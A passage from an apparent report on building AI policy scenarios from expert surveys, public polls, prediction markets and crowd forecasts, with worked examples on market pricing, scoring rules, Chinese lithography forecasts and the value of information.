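P × (1 − P) = average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that expert *i* gives. The first part is the experts' own uncertainty about the event, and the second is their disagreement. The table compares three panels with the same mean.

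| Panel | Mean | Total variance | Experts' own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 35% | 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Half say 5%, half say 65% | 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| 35% of experts are certain it will happen, 65% that it won't | 0.35 | 0.228 | 0 | 0.228 |

All three panels would give the theft the same score. Both parts can be large on real questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to each part.

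The next step is to find out why the two camps disagree. Perhaps the 5% camp expects companies to keep their models on hardware that nobody can copy from, while the 65% camp believes foreign spies already work at those companies. This suggests two scenarios. In one, security holds, possibly because companies have also shut out the independent researchers who used to test their models. In the other, an employee smuggles the model out. The driver is security at AI companies, and the theft is one possible result.

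The government can test its plans against both scenarios without anyone having to settle on a probability for either. It can then see whether the plans still work if the camp it finds less convincing turns out to be right.

The number of respondents who hold each view should count for little, because it depends on who was invited and who took part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. They reweighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location, but reweighting cannot recover an opinion held only by people who declined.

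Their survey is nevertheless the best evidence so far on where the important disagreements about AI's economic effects lie. Economists, AI experts and other groups estimated how likely the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were, then forecast economic growth and employment in each. If people disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, their forecasts would converge once they assumed the same scenario.

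Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it. In the rapid scenario, the median AI expert expected American growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, while the median economist expected 3.5%. The typical economist's own forecast ranged from 1% at the 10th percentile to 7% at the 90th.

A finance ministry limited to three scenarios might therefore do better to include two with rapid AI progress, one where the economy booms and one where it barely changes, than to use the usual slow, medium and fast. The finding also supports the British decision to treat job losses as a separate driver, because these experts disagree about how closely job losses depend on what AI can do. It is less relevant to theft or blackouts, which were not among the outcomes covered.

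AI experts still disagree about the pace of progress. A quarter of those surveyed gave the slow scenario 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. There could be two camps or an even spread of views behind these figures, so planners should look at the whole distribution before deciding that there are two views to write up.

Some disagreements among panelists don't justify writing two scenarios. When panelists disagree about whether AI has already reached the slow scenario, they may be interpreting the same words differently or have different experience with current systems. Rewriting the question may remove the disagreement.

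Sarma and colleagues think structured disagreement matters more than consensus, and they want to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. Better measurements may settle a dispute about facts, so it might be worth waiting for them. A dispute about theoretical models, such as whether automated research would speed up without limit or run into a shortage of chips, can last for years and is a good source of scenarios. People who differ only in their values can read the same scenario and disagree about whether they would like to live in the world it describes.

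Choosing events that experts disagree about also misses those that nearly everyone underestimates. Todd found that almost nobody had predicted AI's progress in mathematics. A team that considered only questions that divided experts could easily have left out this progress, although it would have mattered to any government that funds research.

### What the public expects, fears and wants

Polls of the public can measure what people expect, what worries them and what they want governments to do. Researchers often ask about all three in one questionnaire, but each is relevant to scenarios in a different way.

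In the LEAP round of April and May 2026, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Two thirds of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 39% thought it would make them worse at making difficult decisions. The public sample is weighted to represent the country, but it consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, so its members may know more about AI than the average voter.

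Experts are sometimes more worried than the public. They gave a 62% chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the public gave it 35%. A team that polls the public may therefore get fewer disasters for its list than it expected.

Neither figure is good evidence of what AI will do. If voters' fear of a blackout doubled, the grid would be no easier to hack. But public opinion can directly affect events that depend on votes, protests or purchases. Politicians may restrict AI because voters want them to, and companies may withdraw a product that customers refuse to use. For such events, a poll measures one of the causes, even if the public's beliefs about the technology are wrong.

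Public opinion matters more for some of the government's six events than for others. It could help or hinder a US–China agreement to limit AI training (C), and it would affect what politicians do after AI has automated most AI research (A). It has almost no influence on whether thieves can copy a model (F), but the rest of that scenario could still include public reaction, because people might demand that the government take over AI companies once the theft is in the news.

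Questions about policy are particularly useful because they show what people may demand. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 13.7% supported a job guarantee and 37.4% a universal basic income. The general public supported all three. If only economists wrote a set of scenarios, they could easily assume that governments will respond to job losses with training courses. The public's support for a job guarantee is a good reason to add a scenario in which voters push a government into adopting one, whether or not that would be wise.

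People can support a policy in a questionnaire without caring enough to change their vote. Before making public pressure a driver, planners should look for signs that people would act on their views, such as strikes, petitions or election results. The Centre for Future Generations left a public backlash out of its final parameters. That may suit a set of scenarios about the technology, but a minister who has to win an election would probably want a backlash included.

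The timing of changes in poll results helps to distinguish lasting opinions from reactions to the news. If worry about AI-aided attacks jumps after a well-publicised break-in and returns to its old level two months later, the jump was mostly a reaction to the coverage. A planner could still add the break-in to the list of candidate events, but should base that choice on what the attackers managed to do rather than on the rise in worry.

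Some opinions about AI change more slowly than the news. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice between summer 2025 and spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, despite nine months of headlines about AI. The experts' average rose almost three times as much, from 7.86 to 8.06.

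## What prediction markets and crowd forecasts can contribute

Prediction markets and crowd forecasts can give planners current probabilities for some candidate events, mostly those that are near-term and easy to define. People can trade in a market whenever news arrives, so its estimate can change within minutes. Crowd forecasting platforms also let people revise their forecasts at any time. Survey answers, by contrast, can be months old by the time planners read them.

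### How a price suggests a probability

A contract on a yes-or-no event usually pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The law firm Dechert, in *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, describes a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York on a certain day. In the example, a buyer pays $0.75 and receives $1 after 10 inches fall. At that price, someone who thinks heavy snow is 85% likely would expect to gain by buying, and someone who thinks it is 60% likely would expect to gain by selling. Their trades move the price until the two sides balance, so people read 75 cents as a 75% chance.

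The single probability shown on an exchange's website can obscure a wide gap between buying and selling prices. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance that the AI company would be worth between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when it went public. A "yes" contract cost 68.3 cents and a "no" contract cost 37.3 cents. Buying "no" at that price is equivalent to selling "yes" at 62.7 cents, and the 65.5% shown was the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3.

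For a value between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, the same calculation gives a range of 3.2 to 11.1 cents, which the site showed as 7%. Neither a trader who thought the probability was 4% nor one who thought it was 10% would have had a reason to trade. The trading volume across all seven possible answers was $319,365.

Other AI contracts are closer to what a government might plan for. On 10 October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., Polymarket's traders gave Anthropic a 40% chance of pausing AI training by the end of the month (*Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026) and the AI bubble a 6% chance of bursting by the end of the year (*Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026).

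The hypothetical government's list includes a similar event, a collapse in AI investment (E), which it gave a 25% chance by the end of 2030. Extending the market's figure to that date would be an unreliable way to replace this guess. If the 6% risk recurred every 82 days until then, the total would be 69%, but a true risk of 1.5% per 82 days would give a total of 25%. A difference of 4.5 cents in the price of a short contract therefore determines whether a collapse by 2030 looks likely or unlikely. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant.

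Short-term contracts have some record of accuracy. Thoelcke (2026), in *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November*, reports that traders got the direction of the chip maker's share price right nearly 79% of the time across hundreds of markets, then missed badly in October. The 79% is hard to interpret without the prices, which show how confident traders were. An average confidence of 79% would mean they judged their uncertainty well, whereas 95% would mean they were overconfident. The markets also all concern one company's shares, so they amount to far fewer than hundreds of independent tests.

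### Forecasts without money

Metaculus and similar platforms ask people for a probability instead of a bet. *Modernizing Defense Through Crowdsourcing* calls these platforms "prediction polls" and says they take a simple or weighted average of the answers, with weights usually based on past performance. Suppose three people answer 10%, 20% and 60%. The simple average is 30%. If the third person has a poor record and counts half as much as the others, the average falls to 24%.

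A platform has to score people to know who has a good record. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. Someone who says 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they believe. Some platforms rank people by a relative Brier score, which compares them with others who answered the same questions, so nobody can raise their rank by choosing easy ones.

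The Brier score gives forecasters little reason to be careful about rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores only 0.00008 worse on average than one who says 1%. Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Even so, about a hundred such questions have to resolve before one of the events is likely to have happened and revealed the error.

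These platforms also depend on funding. In May 2025, RAND (2025) wanted its crowd forecasting programme to become the world's leading one on policy questions, but the programme has since closed. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then moved to the University of Maryland as INFER before becoming the RAND Forecasting Initiative. According to its archive, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions.

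The archive keeps the rankings and the 298 questions that the programme scored, but it does not list the forecasters' 183,752 written explanations as preserved. A scenario team would probably have found the explanations more useful than the rankings, because they contain the causes and obstacles that forecasters had in mind. The question archive also lacks the other 111 questions, including at least two that the programme left unscored because they concerned later dates.

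### Why prices for distant events mislead

Money in a prediction market is tied up until the contract settles or the trader sells the position. Suppose a safe bond pays 5% a year and the exchange pays no interest. If an event has a 60% chance, a contract that pays $1 if it happens and settles in four years is worth $0.60 ÷ 1.05⁴ = $0.49 today. If traders all agreed on 60% and paid what the contract was worth, a planner who read the price as a probability would put the chance at 49%.

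The "no" contract is worth 0.40 ÷ 1.05⁴ = 0.33 by the same reasoning. Together the two contracts are worth 82 cents, but exchanges keep their combined price close to $1 because one of them is certain to pay out, so at least one must be overpriced. Buying "yes" is worthwhile only below 49 cents, and buying "no" only if "yes" costs more than 67 cents. Between those prices, traders who hold their contracts to the end have no reason to correct the price, even if they all agree that the chance is 60%.

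The distortion is worse for small probabilities. A trader who is certain that a 2-cent contract will never pay can buy "no" for 98 cents and receive $1 four years later, a gain of about 2%, while the bond would have earned nearly 22%. On these assumptions, betting against an impossible event would match the bond's return only if the contract's price reached 18 cents. Traders can sell early if the price drops, but then they are also betting on what other traders will do.

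Some exchanges now pay interest on positions, which reduces the problem. The last column below gives a rough upper limit on the price, four years before settlement, of a contract on an event that cannot happen. It assumes that bonds pay 5% and that traders hold their contracts until settlement.

| Exchange | Yearly interest on open positions | Where it applies | Price an impossible event could keep |
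|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 3.50% (December 2026) | All markets, for eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250 | About 6 cents |
| ForecastEx | 3.13% (July 2026) | All its event contracts | About 7 cents |
| Polymarket | 4.00% (March 2026) | 13 political markets | About 4 cents |
| Polymarket | None | Everything else | About 18 cents |

The interest rates come from Kalshi, Interactive Brokers' *Prediction Markets* (for ForecastEx) and Polymarket's *What are we doing?*. Polymarket's 13 markets cover American elections, the fate of several national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but not AI. Of the government's events, a halt in Taiwan's chip exports (B) has a probability of 8%, and a binding agreement between the United States and China (C) has a probability of 7%. On an exchange that pays no interest, four-year contracts on them could trade at those prices even if both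 events were impossible.

In *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, Ed Kaim, whose firm Quantcha makes tools for traders, describes a contract on the Seattle Seahawks winning a Super Bowl nine months away. It cost 10.5 cents on Polymarket and 8.5 cents on Kalshi. If Kalshi's price was right, a bet against the team on Polymarket would cost 89.5 cents and be worth 91.5 cents on average, a gain of 2.2%. A government bond at the rate Kaim uses would earn about 3.3% in that time. Polymarket's price was probably wrong, but traders could expect to earn less by correcting it than by holding the bond.

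Kaim also argues that markets that pay no interest attract too little money to be reliable. About $30,000 would have bought every "no" contract on offer in the Seahawks market, whereas it took roughly $600,000 to move the price of a contract on JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election by a tenth of a percentage point. Polymarket pays interest on the Vance contract. Part of the difference may be that more people want to bet on a presidential election. Either way, a market on an obscure AI event is likely to resemble the Seahawks market more than the Vance one.

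### Events that markets price badly or not at all

A contract on a catastrophe is worth buying only if the winners can collect. An attack that blacks out a national grid (D) might also close the exchange or destroy the records needed to settle the contract. Under Kalshi's rules, the exchange determines a fair way to divide the payout if missing data prevent a normal settlement. If traders expected to be paid in only half of the cases where the grid failed, a $1 contract on an event with a 12% chance would be worth 6 cents.

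The price of a prediction market contract on human extinction would not measure the risk, because nobody would be paid for a correct "yes". Crowd forecasts have a similar problem, since a forecaster who answers 0% gets the best possible score in every future where anyone survives to check the forecast. For smaller disasters, the market price could be too high, because people who would suffer from the event may buy the contract as insurance, even if they expect to lose money on average.

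Before anyone can trade on an event, an exchange has to word it so that strangers will agree on whether it happened. This is easier for some of the government's six events than for others. A collapse in investment could be defined as a named share index falling by half, and customs data could show a halt in chip exports. The theft of a leading model (F) is much harder to word, because the thieves want to hide it and the company may too. An exchange could ask whether a company will announce a theft, but the price would then partly reflect how open the company is. The automation of most AI research (A) requires an agreed way to measure research, and even for a pause in training, the exchange must specify how long it has to last and who can confirm it.

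Commercial appeal also affects which questions get markets. An exchange earns little from a question that few people want to trade on, even if a ministry would like to know the answer. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), reports that in the first ten weeks of 2026 people opened sports markets on Polymarket at more than seven times the previous year's rate, and political markets at 1.4 times.

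The questions open on prediction markets and forecasting platforms are a biased list of candidate events, because they favour events that will be settled soon, leave a public record and interest traders. A government that built its list from them would be more likely to include Anthropic's share value than the theft of Anthropic's models. It is safer to use these questions only to check a separate list for omissions, because an event then stays on the list even if no platform has a question about it.

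### Six forecasters per question

Planners can avoid this bias by writing scenarios first and then asking forecasters about them. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, did this in spring 2023 at a two-day workshop with around 20 subject experts and experienced forecasters. According to Metaculus, the organisers began with four scenarios for 2030, which varied in how suddenly very capable AI arrives, how many developers have it, and whether companies and countries cooperate.

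Experts then named developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked these "indicators". For the top twenty or so, the organisers identified policies that might affect them and wrote forecasting questions. On average, 5 or 6 people answered each question. Metaculus published the median forecasts and rated their resilience as "low to moderate", which means more information or more forecasters could easily change them.

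A simple calculation supports that warning. If individual answers typically lie 20 percentage points from the average, the average of six answers has a standard error of 20 ÷ √6, or about 8 points. Another six equally good people could easily have produced a figure 8 points higher or lower. Such a group can distinguish an event it considers unlikely from one it expects, but not a 30% chance from a 40% one. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful when people have spent two days in a workshop together hearing many of the same arguments.

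One question compared the effects of policies on AI hardware. Forecasters put the chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% in one case and 68% in the other. The size of that gap is very uncertain. Its direction could be more reliable if the same people answered both versions, because a forecaster's optimism would affect both answers equally. If all six forecasters moved their estimates the same way, we could reasonably conclude that they expected the policy to matter, though not that it would matter by exactly 17 points.

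Precise wording had a drawback here too. The organisers defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Anyone can check whether an official made such a statement, but the definition would exclude a grave incident that governments kept secret and might include a minor one that alarmed a minister.

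Participants' stories may have been more useful for choosing events than their percentages. In one story, terrorists use a language model to find and fabricate blackmail material on politicians in five countries. Several politicians resign, and the scandal makes governments willing to pause AI development. A planner could add the blackmail campaign to a list of candidate events without relying on any estimate of its probability. One background assumption in the story was that China would stay at least five years behind, but the measured lag was about seven months by August 2026, so the story's background needs more checking than its central event.

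### Six experts and a crowd on Chinese lithography

RAND compared forecasts from a small panel with those from a larger crowd in *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. China depends heavily on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and export controls restrict which ones it can buy. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and an older generation uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV).

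In autumn 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its crowd whether a Chinese organisation would produce DUV machines capable of high-volume manufacturing, at 140 wafers or more an hour, before 2026, and whether one would produce or sell EUV machines capable of 90 wafers an hour before 2030. The Chinese news site Guancha discusses the two questions in detail in *兰德想预测中国光刻机的未来，但它问错了问题* ("RAND wants to predict the future of China's lithography machines, but it asked the wrong question", 2026).

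Six experts completed a three-round Delphi workshop in one day, while 80 crowd forecasters had five weeks. The experts gave the DUV machine a 25% chance and the crowd gave it 37%. For EUV, the experts said 10% and the crowd said 45%. RAND concluded that the answer on DUV was no and that the experts had been 12 percentage points more accurate, mainly because they saw how little time China had.

One question is very weak evidence that experts forecast better than the crowd. The experts gave the correct answer a 75% chance, and the crowd 63%. Someone who started with no opinion about which group was better should now put the chance that it was the experts at 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.63), or 54%. The EUV question will be a better test because the two groups differ far more on it, but the programme that asked it no longer exists.

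Even the answer on DUV is not entirely clear. Guancha reports that a Chinese DUV machine was in trials at a chip factory by early 2026, and that some sources put its output at nearly 200 wafers an hour, well above the threshold. Nobody had shown that it could do this reliably in normal production, so whether it counted as "capable of high-volume manufacturing" depends on how much proof a judge requires.

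There is also reason to be cautious about the experts' agreement on EUV. One of them began at 75%, and by the third round all six were between 10% and 15%. Group pressure may have contributed, because RAND added an open discussion after the first round, which could have weakened the panel's anonymity. In the crowd forecast, people who joined in the final week raised the probabilities, mostly arguing that political will and money could overcome the shortage of time.

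Both groups named similar factors, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a summary of the report. This may be the most useful result for a scenario team. If it holds elsewhere, a team could get a reasonable list of drivers from a crowd without specialists, then consult specialists about how long things take.

### Where markets and crowds help planners

These methods work best for events a few months away. At a 5% interest rate, a three-month contract loses only about 1.2% of its value, so interest distorts its price very little. Several contracts on the same event with different deadlines can also suggest when it will happen. If "by March" costs 20 cents and "by June" costs 35, traders see about a 15% chance that it happens between the two dates. A planner could use such prices to decide which parts of a scenario set to update first. Axios' *How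 crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes the same limit for crowds, which do well on specific near-term events but struggle with the broad questions policymakers care about.

A sudden change in a market price can be useful even if the new price is wrong. When Polymarket priced a training pause at Anthropic at 40%, 24/7 Wall St. noted that people had considered the idea fringe only months before. A government with no such pause on its list of events would have had good reason to consider adding it that day. Before adding it, the government should check how much money was behind the price and whether prices on other platforms had moved too, because a small trade can move the price in a market with little trading. Someone with inside knowledge may also be trading, which is unfair to the other traders but can make the price a better warning.

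Forecasts can also test planners' assumptions. CSET's *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* used interviews and a survey to establish what experts believed, then compared their views with forecasts from the crowd on Foretell. Suppose the hypothetical government assumes in every scenario that China will have no EUV machines of its own before 2030. RAND's crowd gave almost even odds that this was wrong, which is a good reason to examine the assumption, though not to abandon it.

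A separate analysis, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), supports the assumption. Using ASML's history as a guide, it forecasts advanced DUV in China in the mid-2030s and commercial EUV production in the late 2030s. It treats the RAND and Metaculus forecasts as useful but sensitive to wording. Its milestone is stricter than RAND's because it requires large-scale commercial use, not just a capable machine, so the two forecasts may differ more than the underlying opinions do.

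Guancha objects that both questions miss what matters. China already owns hundreds of ASML's DUV machines and can use them to make advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes. The AI Futures Project agrees that this works for one generation of advanced chips, but points out that China can expand production only with better machines of its own or with imports that the Dutch government controls. A government that wants to know how much computing power China will have in 2030 would learn more by asking how many advanced chips China will produce that year than by asking who built the machines.

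## Procedures that link scenarios to forecasting questions

Planners who write their scenarios first and derive questions from them are less likely to end up with precise but unhelpful questions, such as the two about Chinese lithography machines. A prominent proposal to do this is Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), an article in Foreign Affairs. Tetlock, a political scientist, recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament set up by a US intelligence research agency. The best of them scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information.

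### Scenarios first, questions second

Scoblic and Tetlock think that scenarios often cover too wide a range of futures to guide officials, while forecasts answer questions that are too narrow. Their example of a wide range is a RAND study that described four versions of China in 2050: "Triumphant", "Ascendant", "Stagnant" and "Imploding". An official who has to prepare for everything from dominance to collapse still doesn't know what to do first. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a clash in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year. But the official wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over decades, and nobody can define "threaten" and "interests" precisely enough to score a forecast of that.

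They therefore suggest writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario. Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. For example, "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. For "Triumphant China", their questions included whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when China's international television network would have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America. If the forecasts for the whole cluster moved in the same direction, the United States might adjust its strategy.

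An answer to a forecasting question should change planners' estimates more if it is much likelier in one scenario than in the others. Suppose planners give "Triumphant China" a 25% chance, and think growth above 10% has a 5% chance in that scenario and a 1% chance otherwise. A "yes" would raise the scenario's probability to 62.5%, but a "no" would lower it only to 24.2%. China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023. With these invented numbers, that is almost no evidence against the scenario, because even a triumphant China would rarely grow by more than 10%. A lower threshold would probably have been more useful.

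American intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements, since the 1960s. People who use such lists tend to see evidence for the scenario they already have in mind, and they often misjudge which events matter. Axios' *A new science of prediction* gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that journalists ignored when the original paper came out in 2012.

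Scoblic and Tetlock argue that question clusters reduce these problems. Precise wording prevents disputes about what counts as a large troop movement. Questions whose answers could disprove a scenario make it harder to see only confirming evidence, and a varied cluster limits the damage if one sign turns out to be unimportant. Most important, they argue, a forecast can change before anything has happened. If the forecast probability that China will take Itu Aba rises from 10% to 20%, the US Navy can respond while Taiwan still holds the island.

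They also concede that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing three to five years ahead, so the questions have to be short-term. A later paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), reports more encouraging results on the spread of nuclear weapons. Someone who acted whenever the experts' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases, with false alarms in 4% of the others. But nuclear programmes usually take years, so the result may not apply to AI.

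### The exchange in Foresight

The forecasting journal Foresight reprinted Scoblic and Tetlock's article in 2021 with six commentaries. Several commentators relied on the distinction between risk, where people know enough to give odds, and uncertainty, where they may not. An insurer can use past crash records to estimate how many drivers will crash next year, but nobody has records of earlier worlds with superhuman AI. In *Scenarios with Probabilities for Financial Forecasting*, Batchelor (2021) writes that the commentaries set out "important obstacles" to assigning probabilities to uncertain events.

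In *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, Robert Fildes, another of the six, recalls that the commentators accepted that superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record, were better than others, but thought the advantage too small to be decisive. He would rather have superforecasters check whether a scenario still fits the facts as events unfold, and help eliminate what is implausible or inconsistent. This is a smaller task, but it lets them veto scenarios. A forecaster with that veto in 1972 would probably have removed Shell's B3 scenario, which was written because it was impossible.

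In their reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) argue again for combining the two approaches because each has its own strengths. They had argued in their original article that a person can consider the distant future uncertain and still put odds on nearer events. This answers part of the objection, since a forecaster can predict economic growth in 2023 without knowing the probability of the "Triumphant China" scenario.

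But the calculation about Chinese growth also needed the 5% and 1% estimates of how likely very fast growth is in different kinds of world. Only one of those worlds will ever exist, so nobody can keep a record of how accurate such estimates are. The commentators' objection is strongest here. Forecasters may predict the answers to a cluster of questions very well while the planners are wrong about what the answers mean.

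### A first trial with three scenarios

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe a simplified trial of the proposal on Foretell, the platform that later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They crossed tensions between the United States and China with the fortunes of the AI industry, which gave four possible scenarios for 2025. They wrote three and, after consulting experts, omitted the one in which tensions fall and the industry declines because they considered it unlikely. They made this choice before the crowd answered any questions about that scenario.

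Page and colleagues broke each scenario into "predictors", such as rising tensions, and chose measurable quantities for each predictor, such as trade and visas. They then compared the crowd's forecast for each quantity with a projection of its past trend:

trend departure = gap between forecast and projection ÷ width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

The crowd expected trade between the two countries in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection. Dividing this difference by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9. Averaging that with the departures for three other quantities gave a departure of 0.6 for rising tensions.

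They concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. However, the largest departure by far, 5.2, was for remote software jobs, which pointed to the third scenario, "Virtually Integrated". If they had added up the departures for and against each scenario, "Virtually Integrated" would have scored 4.3, "Tense Economic-Security Balance" 1.0 and "Domestic & Securitized" −4.3.

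Page and colleagues rightly chose not to calculate scores for whole scenarios, because doing so would have magnified any errors in how they selected and weighted the predictors. By 2025, the AI industry had boomed and tensions had risen, as in the scenario "Tense Economic-Security Balance". But without those scores, the useful conclusion depended on how they interpreted the numbers, and other analysts could have interpreted them differently.

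### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

The platform's later owners turned these steps into a set procedure. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes how a team breaks a broad issue into drivers and then into signals, which are measurable quantities or events that show where a driver is heading. Once people forecast the signals, the team combines the results into a dashboard, report or index.

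Integrated Strategic Forecasting, which Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus published in 2026, adds scenario writing to this routine. Their AI example asks how AI will change now that companies offer agents as desktop products. The procedure has five steps, illustrated here with invented details for that question:

1. **Scoping.** The team settles the topic, the aims, the period and who will use the results. A labour ministry might want to know by 2028 whether to retrain office workers.
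2. **Decomposition.** Experts write scenarios in the usual way, then break them into drivers, smaller drivers and signals. One driver might be how far employers trust agents to work unsupervised, and one signal might be whether insurers cover the agents' mistakes. The team turns signals into resolvable questions, such as "Will at least three of the country's ten largest business insurers exclude losses caused by AI agents by 31 December 2027?", and keeps those with a high value of information.
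3. **Forecasting map.** The team arranges the questions by signal and driver and decides which matter most. It can then see, for instance, that five questions concern employers' trust and none concerns the price of agents.
4. **Reintegration and tracking.** As forecasts change, the team feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. If an answer is surprising or contradicts an important assumption, the team goes back to the decomposition.
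5. **Resolution and repetition.** The team briefs policymakers on the updated scenarios, ideally when they are due to revise their plans, and starts again.

Because the scenarios come before the forecasts, a low probability from the crowd can't keep an event out of the first draft. Experts can still leave the event out, as the Foretell trial showed. Forecasts don't affect which events are chosen until the fourth step.

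Forecasters' explanations of their answers can suggest new events for a scenario. A forecaster who is asked about shipping near Taiwan might mention that an earthquake could stop chip exports without any conflict. Forecasts can also give writers a reason to change an event that is already in a scenario. If forecasters move most of the probability of an export stop from 2030 to 2028, the writers should probably move the event too, because a stockpile that takes three years to build would then be ready too late.

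Removing an event needs more care. A team can reasonably remove an event that has become impossible, or move one that has happened into the background of every scenario. A lower probability is a weaker reason for removal, because the event's expected loss may still be larger than that of a more likely event. If the chance of an export stop fell from 8% to 4%, its expected loss would still be 3.6, compared with 1.4 for the US–China agreement (C), which has a 7% chance.

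The filter in the second step could also remove an event without anyone deciding to. The theft of a leading model (F) is hard to turn into a resolvable question, so it might stay in the story but be left off the map. After several updates, officials would have heard new figures about the other events but none about the theft.

### What the answer to a question is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to be if the answer to a question is known first. Suppose the hypothetical government can build up a stockpile of chips at a cost of 3. If Taiwan's exports stop, the stockpile saves 45, half of the loss of 90. The chance of a stop is 8%, so preparing now is worth:

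0.08 × 45 − 3 = 0.6

Now suppose the government could first wait for a warning sign, such as insurers refusing to cover ships bound for Taiwan. The sign has a 10% chance of appearing. The probability of an export stop is 0.44 if it appears and 0.04 if it doesn't, which still averages to 0.08. With the sign, preparing is worth 0.44 × 45 − 3 = 16.8. Without it, preparing is worth 0.04 × 45 − 3 = −1.2, so the government does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth:

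0.10 × 16.8 + 0.90 × 0 = 1.68

The question of whether insurers will withdraw is worth 1.68 − 0.6 = 1.08, which is also the most the government should pay to have it answered.

This calculation assumes that waiting has no drawbacks, but other countries would see the same warning and buy chips too. With these numbers, waiting is still better unless a late stockpile costs more than 13.8, which is over four times the original price. It is also still better as long as a late stockpile saves at least 20.5 of the 45. If the stockpile takes a year to build and the warning comes a month before the exports stop, the government should prepare now.

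Even a free and timely sign will miss many cases. There is a 3.6% chance (0.90 × 0.04) that exports stop without the sign appearing first. These cases make up 45% of those in which exports stop, and a government that waits for the sign would be unprepared for them. It accepts this risk because preparing without a sign costs more than it saves on average, but a minister should be told about the risk before agreeing to wait.

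Some measures ignore the decision and look only at how far an answer would move the forecast. One is the expected squared change. For the insurers' sign, it is:

0.10 × (0.44 − 0.08)² + 0.90 × (0.04 − 0.08)² = 0.0144

This figure would be the same whether the stockpile cost 0.5 or 20. But at 0.5 the government should build it whether or not the sign appears, and at 20 it should never build it, so the answer would be worth nothing in either case.

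*CruxBench* (2026) points out that measures of uncertainty and measures of decision quality can rank the same questions differently. The table compares the insurers' sign with two other invented signs for the same event. The stockpile again costs 3.

| Warning sign | Chance it appears | P(B) if it appears | P(B) if not | Expected squared change | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers withdraw | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.0144 | 1.08 |
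| Rare and dramatic | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0049 | 0 |
| Common and mild | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.60 |

The dramatic sign moves the forecast about three times as much as the mild one, but it is worthless to this government because it wouldn't change the decision. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a stop is above 6.7% (3 ÷ 45), and the chance is above that whether or not the dramatic sign appears. The mild sign is useful because the chance falls below 6.7% if it doesn't appear, so the government can avoid an unnecessary stockpile.

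A team that filters forecasting questions by value of information has to know which decision the answers will inform. For example, a finance ministry and a navy could use the same scenario about Taiwan but need different questions.

### Conditional trees

Planners have to find good warning signs. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for doing this at the Forecasting Research Institute. A conditional tree ends in a long-term outcome and includes earlier events that would make that outcome more or less likely. In this study, the outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

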